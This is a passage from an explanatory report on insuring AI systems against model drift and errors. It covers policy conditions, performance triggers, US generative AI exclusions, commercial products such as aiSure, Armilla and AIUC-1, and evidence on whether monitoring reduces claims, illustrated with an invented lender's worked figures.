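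An insurer can write a clause that requires notice of changes, but English courts have read such clauses narrowly. The In-House Lawyer's *Insureds’ continuing obligations through the policy period* describes two cases. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that cover did not stop whenever the chance of damage rose, because a hurricane forecast would then end it. In *Ansari v New India Assurance* (2009), the policy ended on any material change to the facts the owner had supplied. The insurer did not have to pay for a fire because the sprinkler system the owner had told it about turned out to be switched off.

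The same article recommends that a clause specify which changes count and normally exclude general economic conditions. It should also let the policyholder reject new terms and end the policy with a refund for the unused period. For the lender, such a clause would apply to a new model version but not to a wave of layoffs, a risk the insurer would still bear. New York law also lets the insurer cancel in some cases. The provisions on cancellation in Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 3426* include a change that substantially increases the risk beyond what the parties contemplated when the policy was issued or last renewed. Cancellation protects the insurer against later losses but leaves the lender without cover when its risk has increased.

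#### Conditions on version and monitoring

A policy can require the lender to use a particular version of a model and check the model's inputs every week. In England, the insurer's remedy for a breach depends on how the term is worded. According to Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent*, the insurer can refuse a claim if the lender breaches a "condition precedent", but can only seek damages, which are seldom worth much, if the lender breaches an ordinary condition.

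If the term is a warranty, a strict promise by the policyholder, a breach suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it. If the lender stops its weekly checks in March and resumes them in May, the insurer does not have to pay for losses during that gap, or for later losses attributable to something that happened during it. If the model began to drift in April and made errors until August, the two sides could dispute whether the August errors are attributable to what happened in April.

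The lender has a defence under the Insurance Act if it can show that the missed checks could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. After layoffs, it could point out that the application forms looked the same, so the checks would have found nothing. Under the New York statute published by the New York State Senate, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of loss within the cover. That wording does not refer to the loss that occurred, so on the same facts the lender might win in England and lose in New York. An English business can agree to harsher terms, provided they are clear and the insurer draws attention to them.

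Civil-law countries use a doctrine of "alteration of risk" and have no equivalent of the warranty. Jing (2014), writing before the English reform, considered the doctrine's remedies much milder than those for breach of warranty.

A lender that uses a hosted model will find it hard to keep a policy condition on the model's version, because the supplier can alter or retire the model during the policy. A workable condition would cover only what the lender controls, such as the model name it requests, and would state what happens when that name expires.

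#### Alerts that nobody acted on

Monitoring produces evidence that both the insurer and the policyholder can use in a dispute. In its August 2026 article *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, the law firm Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts and faults that were visible in the data before the loss.

Ignoring an alert does not automatically defeat a claim. English policies often require reasonable care, but the courts have held that a merely negligent policyholder does not breach such a clause, since people buy insurance partly against their own negligence. According to The In-House Lawyer, a breach requires that the policyholder recognised the danger and did not care whether it happened. The failure must also be the company's own, rather than just an employee's. A lender with a proper procedure should still be able to claim if an employee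 overlooks an alert, but probably not if its directors discuss the alert and decide to do nothing because they have insurance.

California's statutory exclusion is narrower. Blank Rome's *California Corner* explains that state law excludes cover for a policyholder's wilful acts but not for negligence or, generally, for recklessness. An insurer there that wants prompt responses would have to require them in the policy.

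Ignoring a true alarm is more reasonable when many earlier alarms were false. If the policy requires the lender to investigate every alarm, the lender has an incentive to make its monitor less sensitive. The policy could instead specify the alarm threshold and how long the lender has to respond.

#### Performance triggers and adjustable premiums

A performance trigger avoids some of these arguments because the policy pays when a measured figure crosses an agreed line, whatever the reason. It can also set the start date of a gradual loss. Suppose slow growth in freelance work raises the lender's error rate from 2.8% by 0.48 percentage points a year. Without a trigger, insurers from different years could each argue that the loss belongs to another year's policy. With a trigger at 4%, the insured event occurs after two and a half years.

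However, measured figures fluctuate by chance. If the true error rate is 3.5%, a quarter with 2,500 applications would still show more than 4% about 9% of the time. The figures also arrive late and leave out the applicants the lender rejected. A trigger based on AUC would pay nothing if the model still ranked borrowers well but understated everyone's risk.

An insurer can adjust the premium during the policy. Schneider and Szpruch suggest charging for each decision an AI system makes, with lower rates for systems that have better controls. The lender's insurer could charge $10 for each salaried applicant and $50 for each self-employed one, which are their expected costs before any margin. At the original mix this comes to $140,000. If the campaign raises the self-employed share to 40%, the charge rises to $260,000, which matches the new expected loss without anyone having to detect drift.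 After the layoffs, the charge would still be $140,000, although the expected loss had risen to $275,000.

The more closely the premium follows the risk, the less the policy protects the lender against drift. If the insurer raises the premium by $120,000 whenever it expects $120,000 more in claims, the lender pays for the effects of drift itself and is insured only against chance.

#### Limits and exclusions

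A limit caps what the insurer pays, and an exclusion removes cover for some causes of loss, such as failures by a model supplier. Trout and colleagues warn that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the supplier's model or from the customer's settings. The insurer and policyholder may then end up arguing over what the exclusion covers when a claim is made, instead of when the contract is written.

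Limits and deductibles may also apply to each event, so the payout can depend on how many events there were. The six months at 5.2% cause 120 extra errors, costing $60,000. With a deductible of $10,000 per event, the insurer pays $50,000 if the errors count as one event and nothing if they count as 120. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state in advance what links a set of losses into one event, such as a single faulty dataset.

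### Does annual underwriting fail for AI?

Browne Jacobson argues that the risk does change during the policy, because updates, new data and changing users can make a system behave differently a week after the policy starts. Trout and colleagues write more cautiously that it is hard for a one-time assessment to stay accurate. They recommend repeated technical tests and premiums based on use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the question.

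One of their reasons is that the length of task an agent can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. But that growth is from one generation of models to the next. A deployed system gains the new abilities only when someone upgrades it, and a policy can require notice of an upgrade. The growth is better evidence that old claims records will be a poor guide to new systems than that a deployed system will change during the policy. A lack of useful claims history need not prevent pricing. Early nuclear insurers had very little history, and they estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. Reactors change slowly, though, so the precedent supports engineering inspections more than it supports leaving an AI system unchecked for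 a year.

An insurer can include expected change in an annual price. If the lender's error rate climbs steadily from 2.8% to 3.28% during the year, the average is 3.04% and the expected loss is $152,000. A one-in-ten chance of a jump to 5.2% at mid-year adds $6,000 to the expected loss. An insurer that estimates these figures badly will lose money on some policies, but it can correct its prices at renewal.

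Cyber insurance has survived much faster change. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers paid heavy claims and then raised premiums sharply. Many also began to scan their customers' systems during the policy. Trout and colleagues credit this "active insurance" with some of the difference between good and bad insurers. The gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. However, the comparison sorts insurers by their loss ratios, so a gap is inevitable and luck accounts for part of it. The market's survival also came at customers' expense. By one estimate the report cites, insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach.

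Shorter policies would limit the damage from a wrong price. If an insurer reprices every quarter, the jump to 5.2% can add at most $30,000 to its costs before the next repricing, compared with up to $120,000 under an annual policy. But repricing works only if the insurer can see the change, and several quarterly renewals could pass before the effect of the layoffs showed up in defaults. Information about outcomes or the local economy would therefore help the insurer more than a shorter contract.

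An annual policy with a deductible, a limit and a requirement to report new versions looks workable for a screening model with fixed weights. An agent that rewrites its own notes and runs on a model its supplier can change is harder to cover this way, because the insurer cannot tell from last year's tests what it is insuring now. If one update harms a hundred customers in the same week, repricing also comes too late, and only a limit, an exclusion or enough capital protects the insurer.

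## What do insurers offer and demand?

In late 2026, a business that used AI might have had cover for the AI's mistakes without knowing it, or might have lost that cover at its last renewal. A smaller number had bought policies that named AI.

For years insurers paid for losses involving AI under ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies, because those policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years earlier (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers responded then with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and they are now doing the same for AI, but faster. One reason Lyons gives is that losses can accumulate. A badly calibrated camera system on a production line can pass thousands of defective units before anyone notices, and each unit may lead to a claim.

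The insurer Chubb tells corporate buyers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, such as negligent advice, discrimination or breach of privacy. An older policy might therefore pay if a rejected applicant sued the invented lender for discrimination. But liability insurance covers claims that other people bring, so it would normally not cover the lender's own bad loans and lost business, which make up the $140,000 a year, whatever the policy's terms on AI.

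Some insurers now cover AI by name. McGee (2026) reported in September that CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (*CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers making similar changes across their main commercial policies, while American insurers focus on exclusions.

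### The American exclusions of 2026

Most American general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional amendments that remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
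| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

None of the forms depends on whether the AI got worse, so a claim can fall within the exclusion even if the system performed exactly as it did in its tests. The link to AI can also be slight. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate and does everything else by hand. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

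According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents, the forms define generative AI as a model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A language-model agent clearly fits this definition. The lender's screening model probably does not, because it produces only a risk score, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. It excludes any actual or alleged use of AI, so it would be more likely to apply to the screening model.

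Insurers have filed these exclusions widely, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain them. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state records up to July 31, 2026. It found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. Each filing lets an insurer use a form in one state, so one filing could lead to thousands of exclusions or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) treats the 2,369 filings as policies in its headline.

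Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes filed forms as tools that underwriters keep ready and apply case by case. It reports an analysis of filings from January to April in which seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the AI exclusions. Regulators had approved more than 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. About 40% were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy has reached its limit.

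In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company, Testudo, sells replacement cover. Competition may slow adoption, because customers can choose an insurer that doesn't use the exclusion. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

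### Munich Re's aiSure

The German reinsurer Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018, but it found few buyers at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022). It now has three main versions. The first backs a guarantee that an AI supplier gives its customers, the second pays a company for losses from its own AI, and the third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

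Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two steps before cover begins. The insurer first examines how the customer builds, updates and monitors the model, and what could go wrong, including unrepresentative training data and drift. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. In an interview with Emerj, Munich Re explained that the threshold for a guarantee depends on how much the chosen measure varies, and that the guarantee holds only for agreed uses of the model. A threshold based on a few calm years could be too strict for a year like 2008.

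Munich Re also sells aiSure with the insurer Mosaic. This version pays when performance crosses a measurable threshold set in advance, according to Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*. It is an indemnity policy, so payment depends on the customer's loss. Reinsurance News reports that using performance data is meant to settle claims without long investigations. AgentInsured puts this version's limit at around 15 million dollars or euros, while Munich Re describes its limits only as flexible.

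The threshold can be very strict. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a guarantee of 100% accuracy for software that finds faults in solar panels and one of 99.9% for detecting card fraud. Under the 100% guarantee, the first missed fault counts as a failure, so Munich Re pays for ordinary errors as well as drift.

In a case much like that of the invented lender, Munich Re insures a model from the company MKIII that helps American credit unions decide on loans. The cover includes losses from prediction errors, "calibration or data drift" and changes in borrowers' behaviour, so on paper it covers the effect of layoffs.

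Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* uses a different baseline, human performance. In its example, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Suppose the lender had such a policy, and its model made 100 errors a year on self-employed applicants where loan officers would make 60. The officers would have avoided at least 40 of the model's errors, so if each error costs $500, the insurer would owe at least $20,000.

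A human baseline protects the lender much less against change in the world. If layoffs made salaried applicants harder for both loan officers and the model to judge, the officers would also have made many of the new errors, and the lender would bear the loss from those. Under a baseline fixed at the model's original error rate, the insurer would bear that loss.

### Armilla's cover with Lloyd's insurers

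Armilla, a Canadian-founded company, issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. One of these insurers, Chaucer, announced the first version of the liability policy in April 2025. Chaucer (2025) lists "model drift (performance degradation over time)" among the causes covered, along with hallucinations and other departures from expected behaviour. The policy was for American customers and covered them worldwide.

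Armilla (2025) describes the trigger broadly, as underperformance that leads to damages, such as an AI system not working as intended or making critical errors. The announcement gives no figure for how far performance must fall. A news article, *AI Insurance Emerges as Chatbot Failures Highlight New Liabilities*, reports that Armilla measures a model's initial performance and compares later results with it. In the article's example, a drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could lead to a claim.

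A policy that required a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy would be nearly useless to the lender. The screening model's accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 93.0% after the advertising campaign and the layoffs. The policy would pay nothing until the model was making 1,280 errors a year, costing $640,000. For a model that is rarely wrong, a trigger based on the error rate works better than one based on accuracy.

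Armilla's policy also covers financial loss that a third party suffers because of hallucination, inaccuracy, drift or "measurable underperformance", according to FF News. If the lender made bad loans using a model it had built itself, it would have no third party to compensate, but it could have a claim if it sold the model to other lenders and they lost money.

In January, Armilla raised its maximum coverage limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026). In February, it and Chaucer launched a combined package, Vanguard AI. According to Armilla (2026), Chaucer's part covers security breaches and failures of technology services, with a $10 million limit. Armilla's part covers the behaviour of AI models where no breach has occurred, with limits of $25 million or more. Rules written in advance set how a loss involving both parts is divided. The package includes certification of the model,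 but the announcement does not explain what is tested or whether anyone repeats the tests during the policy.

### Cover tied to the AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, combines testing with insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to write a standard for AI agents, audit companies against it and charge less to insure safer systems. The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements on subjects such as data leaks, false answers and unauthorised actions.

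ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company with a policy based on the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk before it received cover. ElevenLabs's announcement gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false, but does not specify the insurer, limit or trigger. AIUC has said its policies cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

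An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but to keep it valid a company must have its agent tested again at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a seller of customer-service agents. This is the clearest published demand for checks during the year. The tests use simulated attacks and failures based on real incidents, so they should catch a supplier's update that makes an agent easier to manipulate. They are less likely to show that customers have started asking different questions.

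AIUC may also revise the standard each quarter, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. This keeps the tests relevant to new threats but makes drift harder to measure. If an agent passes 98% of tests in spring and 95% in summer, it may have got worse or the tests may have become harder. The tester would have to repeat some of the old tests to find out.

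Zeltser, a security specialist, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Customers also choose their auditor and decide which agent to certify. He compares this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that claims on badly tested agents would cost AIUC money. Other insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

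| Term | aiSure | Armilla's liability policy | Cover tied to AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A performance figure agreed with the customer | Whether the AI works as intended | Behaviour in simulated attacks and failures |
| Baseline | Past performance, or a human's | Initial performance, by one press account | The requirements of the standard |
| Trigger | A set threshold, in the Mosaic version | Underperformance that causes damage to others | Harm caused by an agent; exact wording not stated |
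| Limit | Around 15 million dollars or euros in the Mosaic version, by one unofficial account | $25 million, or more in the package | Up to $50 million |
| Tests before cover | Review of the model, its data and past results | Initial performance; a certificate in the package | Thousands of simulations and an audit |
| Checks during cover | Not stated | Not stated | Tests at least every three months |

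Insurers negotiate many of these terms with each customer, and the companies' announcements do not include the full policy wording. A buyer would need that wording to learn who calculates the performance figure, what happens when a hosted model's version expires, and whether a failed quarterly test suspends cover.

### Do insurers require monitoring?

Apart from AIUC-1's quarterly tests, most statements about monitoring concern the future. Browne Jacobson writes that monitoring may come to resemble multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that cyber insurers often require. A customer without monitoring would then face a higher deductible, a lower limit or a refusal of cover. Schneider and Szpruch also present continuous monitoring as a future criterion for underwriting.

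aiSure creates a weaker kind of demand. Munich Re looks at a customer's monitoring before it offers cover, and the quality and stability of the model affect the premium. A customer also needs performance data to prove that a threshold has been crossed. But a company could meet that need by calculating its error rate once a year, which is very different from watching a system continuously.

Other insurers ask for less. Chubb advises buyers to record who is responsible for AI, check their suppliers and rehearse possible claims before renewal, but its list does not include continuous monitoring. Testudo advertised its generative AI policy partly by promising that customers would avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits". It controls its risk by choosing customers instead of monitoring them, covering companies that use other firms' systems and turning away developers that modify models.

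Some of the strongest supporters of monitoring sell it. Browne Jacobson relies on an Insurance Post article by Nik Kairinos, who argues that insurers cannot inspect, predict or model these systems from past claims. Kairinos wrote it as chief executive of Raids AI, which sells monitoring for AI systems. Armilla and AIUC sell assessments along with insurance. Their commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and the university researchers Schneider and Szpruch reach a similar conclusion. But none of them reports that monitored customers had fewer losses.

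Monitoring is meant to give an insurer current information when old claims are a poor guide. Browne Jacobson calls it a possible substitute for the missing loss history, though it can replace only part of that history. A monitor may show that the lender's inputs have changed by 0.54 on the stability index, but an insurer needs past claims to know how much such a change usually costs.

Relevant claims are scarce. In 2025 Armilla cited researchers at George Washington University who had counted just over 150 American lawsuits about AI incidents in five years. A later study by the broker Gallagher found that AI lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but the largest groups it listed concerned patents, copyright and misuse of personal data, which offer little evidence of how often, for example, a credit model drifts.

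Cost is another objection, since the lender's $12,000 monitor in the earlier example saved only $10,000 in an average year. An insurer with many similar customers could spread the cost of building a monitor, but each customer's staff would still have to investigate the alarms. Confidentiality is harder to solve because logs of a lender's decisions contain applicants' financial details. The lender might also reasonably refuse to send them to a company that could later use them to dispute a claim. It could share weekly totals instead, but the insurer would then have to trust the lender's calculations.

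Even complete access would not make a poor signal useful to an insurer. An insurer that gave the lender a discount for checking application forms weekly would reward a precaution that does not detect the layoffs.

### Evidence from cyber insurance and telematics

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should make AI safeguards a condition of cover because similar conditions improved cybersecurity. It cites no study that measured the improvement.

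*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Analytics Center, 2023) compared security questionnaires from hundreds of North American organisations with data on cyber claims. Organisations that had "hardened" their computers, for instance by switching off functions they did not need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and the benefit appeared only where an organisation used it for all its important access.

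These are correlations, and organisations that harden their computers are probably careful in other ways too. The study also did not test whether insurers' demands caused anyone to adopt the safeguards. Still, the weak result for multi-factor authentication is a reason to be cautious about comparing these safeguards with AI monitoring. An insurer that asks only whether a customer has a monitor will treat a careful monitor and a useless one the same.

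Cyber insurers can scan a customer's internet-facing systems from outside, find a known weakness and tell the customer to install a patch. An AI insurer cannot detect from outside that a lender's salaried borrowers have become less reliable, and it has no patch to recommend.

Vehicle telematics, in which a device records how a customer drives, provides better evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American car insurer that offered new customers a possible discount for accepting a short period of tracking. They compared how claims changed after tracking ended for volunteers and for other customers. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, so comparing only the two groups' claims during tracking would have exaggerated the effect. They estimated that volunteers were about 30% safer while the device was recording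 them.

*Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) examined driving data from another American programme. After six months, customers braked hard 21% less often on average but did not drive significantly fewer miles. Hard braking is a sign of risky driving but is not itself a loss, so this result is weaker evidence that monitoring reduces claims.

The comparison with AI holds best for the operator's own conduct. Loan officers who know that the insurer tracks how often they overrule the model might check its decisions more carefully, just as drivers brake more gently. The effect might also fade when the tracking stops. But a lender cannot stop a recession or a supplier's update, whereas a driver can respond to a bad score on the next journey. Car insurers can also use claims from millions of similar drivers to estimate the cost of hard braking, while an alarm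 from one company's AI system may mean something quite different at another.

An insurer could test whether monitoring reduces claims by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its AI customers. Suppose 5% of customers without monitoring make a claim each year, and monitoring halves that to 2.5%. With a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. This assumes that claims are independent. If many customers used the same hosted model, one bad update could outweigh everything else in the results.
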